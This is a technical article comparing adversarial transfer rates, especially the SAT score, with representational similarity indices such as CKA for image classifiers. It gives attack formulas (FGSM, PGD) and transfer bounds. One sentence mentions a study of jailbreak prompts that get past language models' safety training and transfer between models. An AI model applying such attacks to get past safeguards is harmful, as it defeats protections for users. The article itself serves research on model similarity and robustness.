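# Adversarial transfer rate as a measure of similarity between neural networks, compared with representational similarity indices

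## Comparing networks by behaviour and by internal representations

Adversarial transfer rate measures how alike two neural networks are in their behaviour. A researcher alters inputs slightly so that one network misclassifies them, gives the altered inputs to a second network, and counts how often it misclassifies them too. Representational similarity indices compare the numbers that each network computes internally for the same inputs and score how closely they correspond. Researchers use both measures to ask whether networks with different designs or training have arrived at the same solution, but the two may not measure the same kind of similarity.

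Most of the work on it concerns image classifiers, and the basic terms are easiest to define there.

### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers, each of which computes a new vector of numbers from the one before it. The vector a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer, and its entries are the activations of the layer's neurons. The last layer produces one score per class. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

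Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss L(x, y), which measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

Every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions with one label each, and a decision boundary is a surface where two regions meet and their classes tie for the highest score. The input gradient at an image x, written ∇ₓL(x, y), is the vector of rates at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes, with the network's weights held fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights instead. A small step along the input gradient raises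 the loss more than an equally long step in any other direction.

### Making an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong or unwanted output. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attack may make. In most work on images, ε limits each pixel value separately, so ε = 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

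The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why changes too small to notice can have such a large effect. The model multiplies the input by a weight vector w and adds up the results. If w has n entries with average size m, a perturbation of size ε that matches the sign of every weight shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of dimensions, while the change to each pixel stays the same. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. For a colour image of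 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the aligned perturbation has nearly 400 times the effect of a random one if the weights are roughly equal in size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised a shallow classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

Deep networks are not linear, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

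xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value that a step has carried outside the budget around the original image back to the edge of the budget. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from many random starting points within the budget. The runs ended at nearly the same loss but at points far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions from the original image. An image therefore has many adversarial examples that raise a given network's loss by about the same amount, but they may not raise another network's loss equally.

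These formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, so the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

### The transfer rate

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that adversarial examples exist and that they transfer between networks. Examples made on one digit classifier also raised the error of networks with other architectures, and of networks that shared no training images with the first. For networks trained on disjoint halves of MNIST, transferred examples caused an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations by about half, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7%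 for noise.

An attacker makes an adversarial example on one network, the source, and then tries it on another, the target. (The security literature often calls them the surrogate and the victim.) The transfer rate from A to B is the share of adversarial examples made on A that also succeed on B. An untargeted attack succeeds on B when the original and the altered input lie on different sides of one of B's decision boundaries, as *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) explains.

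Untargeted transfer is a fairly weak form of agreement between networks because any wrong label counts as a success. Two networks can both misclassify the same altered image while one labels it a bus and the other a snail. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested untargeted attacks and targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted examples made with the methods then available almost never produced the chosen label in another network. If the networks' decision boundaries had coincided, the chosen labels would have transferred too.

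Published rates also differ in which images they count. Liu and colleagues used only images that all five networks classified correctly, since an error on an altered image means little if the target already got the original wrong. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, defines the attack success rate as the share of all altered images that the target misclassifies, including images on which the attack failed at the source. Under this definition, an attack can succeed more often on another network than on its source. In the paper's table, FGSM succeeds on 49.2% of images at its source, the convolutional network ResNet-50, and on 54.6% at VGG-16, another convolutional network. If the rate counted only images that the source misclassified, the source's own rate would be 100% by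 definition.

The choice of attack matters even more. Wang and colleagues kept the source and the budget (16/255) fixed and replaced the single step with ten short ones. Success at the source doubled, and success at every other undefended network fell:

| Network under test | One step (FGSM) | Ten steps (iterated FGSM) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the source) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
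| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% |

A plausible explanation is that the extra steps fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that other networks lack. The transfer rate between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 depends on the attack and the budget, so both must be specified. The rates differ between the two columns, but the order of the targets is the same, with the three convolutional networks above the four transformers.

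A large distortion budget can hide such differences. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the average distortion was about 23 on the 255-step scale, and most transfer rates were near 80% or above. Examples made on VGG-16 succeeded on ResNet-50 83% of the time, and examples made on ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, succeeded 82% of the time. With only 100 test images and rates this high, the experiment had little power to detect an effect of shared design.

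The transfer rate also depends on which network the adversarial examples are made on. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples to make a network resist them. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the adversarially trained one. Similarity is usually understood to be the same in both directions, so a similarity score has to combine the two rates. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) does this with a score called SAT.

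### Functional and representational similarity

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than fifty measures and sorts them into two families. Functional (or behavioural) measures compare networks' outputs, while representational measures compare the activations of their intermediate layers on the same inputs. The scores most relevant here are grouped as follows.

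| Score | Family | What it compares | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction agreement | Functional | Predicted labels, usually on ordinary inputs | Outputs of both networks |
| Transfer rate | Functional | Errors on inputs altered against one of the networks | Usually the source's gradients, plus the target's outputs |
| Stitching | Functional | Performance after a small trained layer joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other | The insides of both networks, plus some training |
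| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Representational | Each network's table of similarities between inputs | Activations of both networks |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Representational | Which inputs lie closest to a given input | Activations of both networks |

Stitching is a borderline case, since it operates on intermediate layers, but the survey counts it as functional because its score is a difference in performance.

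Outputs are easier to compare than hidden representations because their meaning is fixed. If the third score stands for "cat" in one network, it stands for "cat" in the other. The third neuron of a hidden layer has no fixed meaning, since training could have put the same feature in the ninetieth neuron instead. Reordering the neurons should therefore not change the value of a representational index. An index for outputs should take order into account, because otherwise it would treat two networks as identical even if one labelled every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

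The simplest functional measure is prediction agreement, the share of inputs to which both networks give the same label. It is still commonly used. *FlowGenesis* (2026), for instance, reports both agreement and CKA for independently trained networks on the same 1,000 test inputs. Its weakness is that accurate networks must agree on most inputs, however differently they work. Two networks with error rates of 20% can disagree on at most 40% of inputs, and two with error rates of 2% on at most 4%. Hwang and colleagues gave this as a reason to use adversarial inputs instead, noting earlier evidence that recent networks make highly similar predictions. An attack changes an input so that the source network misclassifies it, and the target network's accuracy on ordinary images does not determine how it responds to the changed input.

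Klabunde and colleagues argue that behavioural and representational similarity measures cannot in general be expected to correlate, and that inferences between them hold mostly in one direction. If two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference, but similar behaviour does not show whether their representations are similar. For example, suppose an invertible linear transformation is applied to one layer's activations and the next layer undoes it. The network's output stays the same on every input, so every adversarial example transfers between the original and modified networks, even though the geometry of that layer may have changed a great deal.

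Networks with similar internal representations can still make different predictions if their final layers differ. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared adversarially trained ImageNet networks at several levels of robustness. As robustness rose, the representations just before the classification layer grew more alike, but the networks agreed less in their predictions. Retraining only the classification layers brought the predictions closer together.

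Transfer rates are also harder to compare with CKA because researchers usually compute CKA on ordinary images and transfer rates on altered ones. Two networks might represent every ordinary image alike but diverge on slightly altered versions, in which case a high CKA and a low transfer rate would both be correct.

### Testing whether two scores agree

The theory allows the two kinds of measure to disagree but doesn't predict how often they do. Researchers have studied this experimentally in more than one type of network. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a link between CKA and transfer success in convolutional image classifiers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) examines the same question in language models, where the attacks are prompts that get past a model's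 safety training and representational similarity is measured using nearest neighbours.

Studies of this kind compute both scores for many pairs of networks and often summarise the result with a correlation coefficient. Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever a higher value of one score always goes with a higher value of the other, even if the relation is not linear. For example, the two columns of attack results from Wang and colleagues rank the seven targets other than the source in the same order, so Spearman's coefficient is exactly 1, while Pearson's is about 0.98.

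Spearman's coefficient is often the more useful of the two here, because the units of transfer rates and CKA values give no reason to expect a linear relationship. Both coefficients need caution when the data points are pairs of networks. Hwang and colleagues compared 69 networks, which makes 2,346 pairs, but each network appears in 68 of them, and one unusual network can shift all 68, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of networks than to the number of pairs.

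## Turning the transfer rate into a similarity score

Hwang and colleagues combine the two transfer rates between a pair of networks into a single score, Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT). For networks A and B the calculation has four steps:

1. Run both networks on a set of test images and keep the images that both classify correctly.
2. Attack A on each of these images, and separately attack B on each of them.
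3. Give B the images altered against A, give A the images altered against B, and count the errors.
4. Average the two error rates and take the natural logarithm of the average in per cent.

In symbols:

SAT(A, B) = ln max{ δ, (100 / 2|X|) · Σ [ 1(A(x_B) ≠ y) + 1(B(x_A) ≠ y) ] }

The sum runs over the set X of images that both networks classify correctly, and |X| is its size. The image x becomes x_A after an attack on A and x_B after an attack on B, and y is the correct label of x. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The small positive constant δ keeps the logarithm defined when no adversarial image transfers.

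Suppose networks A and B both classify the same 4,000 images correctly. If altering the images to attack A makes B misclassify 800 of them, and altering them to attack B makes A misclassify 1,200, the two transfer rates are 20% and 30%. Their average is 25%, so SAT is ln 25 ≈ 3.22.

The logarithm turns equal ratios between rates into equal differences between scores. Doubling the rate adds 0.69 to the score, whether the rate rises from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. Raising e to the power of the score converts it back into a percentage.

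Hwang's team also interpret the score geometrically. An ideal attack would move each image just past the source's decision boundary. If the altered image failed to fool the target, the target's boundary would lie further out, so counting failures would measure how often the two boundaries are noticeably apart. The attack they use, PGD, often moves images well past the source's boundary, so a successful transfer means only that the target has some boundary between the original image and the altered one.

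### Mathematical properties

SAT is symmetric, since swapping A and B only swaps the two terms in the sum. Its maximum is ln 100 ≈ 4.61, which a network scores when compared with itself if the attack always succeeds at its source.

Different networks can reach this maximum too. Hwang and colleagues wanted every network to score strictly higher with itself than with any other, but they prove only that no other network scores higher. In one test, they trained a network for 180 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and compared the final version with earlier ones. The version from epoch 120 scored 4.60, close to the maximum, although 60 epochs of training remained.

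SAT also can't be converted into a true distance. Distances obey the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. Three simple classifiers break this rule. Let each image consist of two numbers, u and v, which are both 2 in one class and both −2 in the other. Classifier A uses the sign of u, B the sign of u + v, and C the sign of v, so all three classify every image correctly. The attack may change each number by up to 5.

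A depends only on u, so an attack on A changes only u and turns (2, 2) into (−3, 2). This also fools B, whose sum is now −1, but not C. An attack on C gives (2, −3), which also fools B but not A. An attack on B changes both numbers and gives (−3, −3), which fools all three.

| Pair | Transfer in one direction | Transfer in the other | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 100% | ln 100 |
| B and C | 100% | 100% | ln 100 |
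| A and C | 0% | 0% | ln δ |

A and B have the maximum score, and so do B and C, but A and C have the lowest possible score. If the maximum score meant a distance of zero, A and C would also have to be at zero distance from each other. Subtracting the score from ln 100 or dropping the logarithm doesn't help, because the transfer rates themselves cause the problem.

Unlike SAT, some representational indices are true distances. One example in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues is orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one network's representations to fit the other's and measures the remaining gap. CKA, the most common alternative to SAT, is not a true distance, so SAT is no worse than CKA in this respect. Still, a map of networks drawn from SAT scores could mislead, because two networks that are both close to a third may have little in common with each other.

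Averaging the two directions loses information, as the same three classifiers show. If the budget is 3 instead of 5, an attack on A turns (2, 2) into (−1, 2), which B still classifies correctly because the sum is 1. An attack on B gives (−1, −1), which also fools A. Transfer is now 0% from A to B and 100% from B to A. The average is 50% and SAT is 3.91, the same as for two networks that fool each other half the time. The average discards the asymmetry, which reflects the fact that B depends on everything A depends on and on something else.

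Transfer between real networks also seems fairly one-sided. To compare a new network with many existing ones using less computation, Hwang and colleagues attacked only the new network and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the others. This one-way score had a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with full SAT, but some correlation is expected because the one-way rate is one of the two rates averaged in SAT. If we ignore the logarithm and assume that the two directions have equal variance, the correlation would be about 0.71 even if the directions were unrelated. Under the same assumptions, 0.82 implies that the two directions correlate at only about 0.34 with each other.

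### Sixty-nine image classifiers

Hwang and colleagues applied SAT to 69 ImageNet classifiers from a public library, PyTorch Image Models. All had an accuracy between 79% and 83%, which limits how much differences in accuracy could affect the score. The team left out networks trained on extra data or by distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. They used 5,000 validation images and ran PGD for 50 steps with ε = 8/255. The average score over all pairs was 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%.

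To find out which design choices mattered, they described each network by 13 components, such as its activation function and its type of normalisation (the rescaling of activations between layers). They trained a regression model to predict a pair's SAT score from which components differed between the two networks. They then shuffled the values of one component at a time to measure how much the predictions depended on it.

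The base architecture mattered most, for example whether the network is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, or a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and computes how they relate. The stem (the first stage of processing) and the input resolution came next. Depthwise convolution, a variant of the usual filter that needs less computation, made little difference.

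The importance of input resolution may be partly an artefact of resizing. When two networks took images of different sizes, the team resized the altered image before giving it to the target network. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which probably weakens a perturbation tuned to individual pixels, so pairs with different resolutions would score lower even if they were otherwise alike.

A regression also can't cleanly separate the effect of being a transformer from the effects of the components that transformers usually contain. All the pure transformers in the sample use GELU as their activation function, and nearly all the classic ResNets use ReLU.

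The team treated the 69 networks as a graph, with SAT scores as the strengths of the links, and used spectral clustering to split it into ten groups, a number they chose beforehand. Spectral clustering looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The largest group had twelve networks, mostly close relatives of ResNet-50. Another contained transformers that keep one patch size throughout, together with two networks that use neither convolution nor attention but divide the image into patches in the same way.

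ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, but its stem, normalisation and activation function are of the kind transformers use, and it was grouped with Swin-T and other transformers. Here, its components predict transfer better than the label "convolutional" does. Other placements are harder to explain. For example, a large-patch version of the transformer ViT was grouped with several convolutional networks. The groups are not sharply separated, and the team describes the block pattern in the raw scores as weak.

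### The same architecture, trained differently

A score of 2.73 is hard to interpret without knowing what two networks of the same design would score. Hwang and colleagues therefore compared versions of ResNet-50 with each other and did the same for ViT-S, a small transformer. The percentages below are converted from their average scores.

| What differs between the versions | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
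|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Optimisation settings, such as learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime, such as data augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The percentages are geometric means because the team averaged logarithms. If one pair has a transfer rate of 5% and another 45%, the ordinary mean is 25%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 15%. The ordinary mean transfer rate across the 69 architectures is therefore probably somewhat above 15%.

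The first row shows that about a third of adversarial examples don't transfer even between two networks that differ only in their random seed. The practical maximum score for independently trained networks under this attack is therefore about 4.2 rather than 4.61.

The gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-S in the second row may come from the different ranges of learning rates used. The team varied ResNet-50's learning rate over a fiftyfold range but ViT-S's over only a fivefold range, because ViT-S's training became unstable at higher values.

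From these numbers Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture makes networks more diverse than training does. I̶n̶ ̶f̶a̶c̶t̶,̶

 the comparison doesn't isolate architecture. The 69 networks also differ in seed, optimisation settings and, to some extent, training regime, as the team acknowledge. For ResNet-50, going from a new seed to a new regime lowers the score by 0.96, and going from there to the mixed set of architectures lowers it by a further 0.54. For ViT-S the two steps are 0.77 and 0.71. Some of the regimes also used different training data, which could affect transfer in its own right. To separate the two influences, someone would have to train many architectures with the same recipe.

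### Dependence on the attack

Transfer rates depend heavily on the attack, but SAT gave similar results when Hwang and colleagues recomputed it for eight of the networks with several other attacks. Scores from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, correlated at 0.98 with those from PGD. With Patch-Fool, an attack designed for transformers, they made examples on ViT-S only and tested them on the other 68 networks, and the correlation was 0.91. Results were also similar with attacks designed to transfer well.

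The scores themselves changed a great deal, however. Under PGD, scores for pairs of the eight networks ran from about 2.0 to 3.4, or roughly 7% to 30% transfer. Under MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the steps so that the examples transfer better, they ran from about 3.7 to 4.2, or 40% to 67%. A score of 3.7 would therefore be above the whole PGD range but near the bottom of the MI-FGSM range. The order of the pairs is fairly stable, but two SAT values are comparable only if they come from the same attack.

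The score also depends on the dataset. In the CIFAR-10 training test, the network at epoch 0 scored 2.84 against its final version, higher than the 2.73 between fully trained ImageNet architectures, although the first pair is clearly not more alike.

Adversarially trained networks pose another difficulty, because the attack often fails even on the source network. Hwang and colleagues measured five adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found an average score of 3.15, or 23%. This was close to the 3.27 for ResNet-50 under different training regimes, so they concluded that adversarial training methods differ from each other about as much as ordinary regimes do.

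I don't think that follows, and the reason is arithmetic.

 

If PGD fools a robust network on only 40% of the images generated to attack it, that network's score with itself is ln 40 ≈ 3.69, and a transfer rate of 23% is more than half the maximum possible. For an ordinary network, whose own rate is nearly 100%, the same 23% is less than a quarter of the maximum. Counting only the images that fooled the source network would make the two cases easier to compare.

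### Comparison with decision regions

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues compared networks' decision boundaries without using adversarial attacks. They picked three training images at random, took the plane through them, and recorded the label each network gave at 2,500 points on it. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that two networks label the same, averaged over 500 triplets. It measures prediction agreement on blends of images, where networks disagree more than on ordinary test images.

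On CIFAR-10, two ResNet-18s trained with a standard optimiser and different seeds agreed on 83.7% of points. Two small vision transformers agreed on 75.1%, and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention, agreed on 66.5%. Convolutional networks had similar regions to each other, while the transformer and MLP-Mixer differed from them and from one another. This fits the SAT results, in which base architecture was also important, but accuracy in these experiments ranged from about 75% to 95%, which could account for part of the difference.

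Networks with the same design and training data can still divide the plane into different regions. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at many widths after deliberately mislabeling a fifth of the training data. Very narrow and very wide networks produced similar regions from run to run. Networks just wide enough to fit the training data split the plane into many small regions, which differed between runs.

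Hwang and colleagues argue that SAT is the more reliable of the two scores on ImageNet. They compared ConvNeXt-T with Swin-T on ten different samples and measured how much each score varied. With about the same amount of computation, the standard deviation was 1.88 percentage points for SAT with 500 images and 4.49 for the boundary score with ten triplets. With ten times the computation, the standard deviations fell to 0.77 and 1.54.

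The advantage is real but smaller than it looks. Somepalli's team used 500 triplets, five times the most used in this test. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, 500 triplets would bring it down to about 0.7, with roughly five times as much computation as SAT. The two percentages also measure different things. One is a share of images and the other is a share of points on a plane, so a smaller standard deviation doesn't by itself mean that SAT is better at telling pairs apart. A measure does that well when its variation is small relative to the differences between pairs.

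Hwang's team also object that 500 triplets cover almost none of ImageNet's more than 160 million possible combinations of three classes. This objection is less convincing, because a random sample can estimate an average well without covering every case.

### Ensembles

If SAT measures a real similarity between networks, it should predict how they perform together. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, and it helps most when they make different mistakes. Hwang and colleagues measured the benefit as an error reduction rate, the percentage by which the ensemble's error falls below the average error of its members. If two networks each have 20% error and their ensemble has 18%, the rate is 10%.

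Across all 2,346 pairs, more similar networks tended to benefit less, with a correlation of −0.32 between SAT and the error reduction rate. SAT accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in that rate, though the team calls the correlation strong. The reported p-value is close to zero, but its calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, and many pairs share a network.

Ensembles of five networks gave a clearer result than smaller ones. The team drew the five networks either from a single cluster or from five different ones, then repeated this with clusters based on Somepalli and colleagues' score and with clusters based on the list of architectural components. Five networks picked at random had an error reduction rate of 14.01%.

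| Basis of the clusters | All five networks from one cluster | Each from a different cluster |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 12.58% | 14.11% |
| Decision regions | 13.74% | 14.05% |
| Architectural components | 14.37% | 14.00% |

The methods barely differ in the right-hand column. Choosing diverse networks by SAT beats choosing at random by 0.10 points, which is roughly 0.02 percentage points of accuracy given the networks' average error of about 19%. In the left-hand column, networks from the same SAT cluster make noticeably worse ensembles, which shows that they share more of their mistakes. The decision-region clusters show the same effect more weakly, and the component clusters show the reverse. SAT is therefore more useful for avoiding redundant networks than for finding an especially good combination.

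The pattern also held on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs. After further training on this set, 16 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and pairs with a higher SAT on ImageNet tended to have a higher ensemble error on the flowers.

### Distillation

The results for distillation are less clear. Hwang and colleagues trained 25 copies of ViT-Ti, a very small transformer, each with a different teacher, to see whether students learn better from teachers similar to them. Because ViT-Ti is much less accurate than the teachers, they measured each teacher's similarity to a larger transformer, DeiT-S, instead of to the student.

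Over all 25 teachers, the correlation between a teacher's similarity to the student and the student's accuracy was −0.32 (p = 0.12). The team then split the teachers by type. Among transformers, the correlation was 0.70 (p = 0.078), so more similar teachers seemed to help. Among the rest, it was −0.51 (p = 0.030), so less similar teachers seemed to help. They suggest that a similar teacher is easy to follow, while a very different one keeps the student from overfitting.

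That explanation is possible but weakly supported. A correlation of 0.70 with a p-value of 0.078 implies only about seven teachers, and the relation was not significant before the split. The best student did have a convolutional teacher. The teachers' accuracy varied little and had almost no correlation with the students' accuracy (0.05).

Distillation appears to make a student network more similar to its teacher. Somepalli and colleagues found that students' decision regions were nearly always closer to their teacher's than those of networks with the same architecture and starting weights trained without distillation.

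### Judging a score without a ground truth

Hwang and colleagues write that comparing similarity scores directly "is not really meaningful", because nobody knows the true similarity of two architectures, so they rely on ensembles. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for representational similarity measures, addresses the same problem with two tests. The first checks whether a measure tracks differences in the networks' predictions. The second checks whether it can distinguish groups of networks constructed so that their relations are known in advance.

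SAT passes a test of the second kind, although its inventors don't present it as one. Networks that differ only in their seed should be more similar than networks with different training regimes, and SAT ranks them in that order for both ResNet-50 and ViT-S. The one-way version of SAT also assigned a ResNeXt-50 from another source and a distilled DeiT-S to the clusters of their originals. The inventors didn't run the rival scores on the same groups, which would have been a direct comparison of the kind they considered meaningless. But a score that rated ResNet-50 and Swin-T as more similar than two seeds of ResNet-50 would plainly be wrong, even if the first pair's similarity has no true value.

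The ensemble experiment resembles the first kind of test, because the benefit of an ensemble depends on how the members' predictions differ. The experiment can't show whether SAT reflects anything about the networks' internal representations.

SAT uses untargeted attacks, so it ignores which wrong label the target gives. Hwang and colleagues found that pairs with a higher SAT also had more cases in which the attack led both networks to the same wrong label. Some of this is automatic, because labels have more chances to match when more examples transfer. The share of transferred examples with matching labels would be a better test.

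Hwang's team mention layer-by-layer comparison of representations as an earlier approach, but they do not compute CKA for their 69 networks. Their baselines are the decision-region score and the list of components. For eight networks, they also use an older measure based on distances to the decision boundary, but its computation often failed to converge. Klause and Bunzel later compared transfer with CKA directly.

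## Input gradients and the other causes of transfer

Under SAT, every successful transfer counts as a sign of similarity, but an adversarial example can also succeed because the target is easy to fool or because the source yields perturbations that work on almost any network. A first-order approximation separates these causes and provides a second behavioural measure, gradient alignment, which requires no attack.

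### The first-order account

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, begin with the effect of a small perturbation δ on the target's loss. Let g_A be the source's input gradient at an image x, and g_B the target's. Then

L_B(x + δ) ≈ L_B(x) + δ · g_B

An attacker who sees only the source chooses δ to raise the source's loss. If the budget ε limits the length of the whole perturbation, instead of the change to each pixel, the best choice is a step of length ε along the source's gradient, δ = ε · g_A / ‖g_A‖. Substituting this gives the rise in the target's loss:

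ΔL_B ≈ ε · ‖g_B‖ · cos θ

Here ‖g_B‖ is the size of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The gradient alignment is cos θ, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A direct attack on the target would raise its loss by ε · ‖g_B‖, so the alignment is the share of that increase that the transferred attack produces.

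Suppose two linear targets, P and Q, both have an alignment of 0.6 with the source and a margin of 1, meaning that the loss must rise by 1 before the label changes. P's gradient has size 1 and Q's has size 3. With ε = 1, the attack raises P's loss by 0.6 and Q's by 1.8, so it changes Q's label but not P's. Ranking the targets by transfer rate would place Q closer to the source, although the two are equally aligned with it.

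The distance d from an image to the target's decision boundary is the margin divided by the gradient size. This distance is 1 for P and 1/3 for Q. To first order, the attack succeeds when the alignment exceeds d/ε, where ε is the attack budget, so the transfer rate is roughly the share of images that meet this condition. When the budget is ten times the distance to the boundary, any alignment above 0.1 is enough, so large budgets make most networks look alike.

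Most image attacks limit each pixel separately and use only the signs of the source's gradient. The share of the direct attack's effect that survives is then

Σ sign(g_A,i) · g_B,i / Σ |g_B,i|

where i runs over the pixel values. Unlike the cosine, this quantity depends on the direction of transfer. The earlier classifiers that used u and u + v have gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71 either way. An attack on the u classifier keeps half of its effect on the other, while an attack in the reverse direction keeps all of it. This is the one-sided transfer that SAT averages away.

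### Sensitive targets and stable sources

Demontis and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained six kinds of classifier, including linear models, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). Each kind had a simple version, with strong penalties on complexity, and a more complex one. They trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images.

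As the formula predicts, alignment correlated with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a direct attack. For each kind of classifier with usable gradients, the complex version had larger gradients and was easier to fool directly. The simple versions made better sources, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. Demontis's team attribute this to the variability of the source's loss. If retraining on a new sample of data changes the loss surface a lot, an attack may exploit a feature found only in that source.

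Gradient size is a usable measure of sensitivity only among models of the same kind. Logistic regression had the largest gradients in the experiment but wasn't the most vulnerable. Tripling all of a linear classifier's scores also triples its gradient and its margin, but it changes neither the labels nor the distance to the decision boundary, so that distance is the safer measure.

Random forests show how far sensitivity can inflate transfer. They have no useful gradients, but Demontis's team found that small perturbations from most of their source models fooled the forests. In one tree, a node labelled an image 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 9 otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the node's label from 9 to 8.

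*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* reports an even clearer case. It tested 100,000 adversarial examples, made on a convolutional digit classifier, against 100 networks that differed from the classifier only in their random starting weights, and against 100 random forests. The average transfer rate was 8% to the networks and 74% to the forests. As a similarity score, the raw rate would place the classifier much closer to a random forest than to a retrained copy of itself.

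### Bounds from alignment and smoothness

The first-order formula assumes that gradients stay nearly constant over the step. A network is β-smooth if its input gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. For such a network, the formula's error is at most βε²/2 for a step of length ε. Doubling ε doubles the predicted effect but quadruples this bound.

*TRS* (2021), a paper on training ensembles whose members share few adversarial examples, uses smoothness to prove bounds on transfer. For a targeted attack, the lower bound has the form

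transfer probability ≥ C − k · √(1 − s_min)

where s_min is the lowest alignment between the two networks over all inputs and labels. C and k are positive under the paper's assumptions, and less smooth networks have a smaller C and a larger k. High alignment therefore guarantees transfer only if the networks are also smooth and accurate, and the attack works at its source.

The upper bound is

transfer probability ≤ (ξ_A + ξ_B) / [ℓ_min − εG · (1 + √((1 + s_max)/2)) − βε²]

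Here ξ_A and ξ_B are the networks' average losses on ordinary inputs, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss either network gives for the attacker's chosen label. G is the largest gradient size, and s_max is the highest alignment. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

The square root √((1 + s)/2) is the cosine between either gradient and the direction halfway between them, where s is the cosine between the two gradients. For perpendicular gradients it is 0.71, so one perturbation can keep 71% of the direct attack's effect on both networks at once. An attacker who follows only the source's gradient would find that direction only by luck.

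Suppose the average losses add up to 0.1, ℓ_min is 5, εG is 1 and βε² is 0.5. The bound is then 3.6% for perpendicular gradients and 4.0% for identical ones, so alignment hardly matters here. If βε² is 3 instead, the bound for perpendicular gradients rises to 34%. Low alignment at the images offers little protection against transfer when gradients change quickly nearby, because two boundaries can run close together and still be perpendicular almost everywhere.

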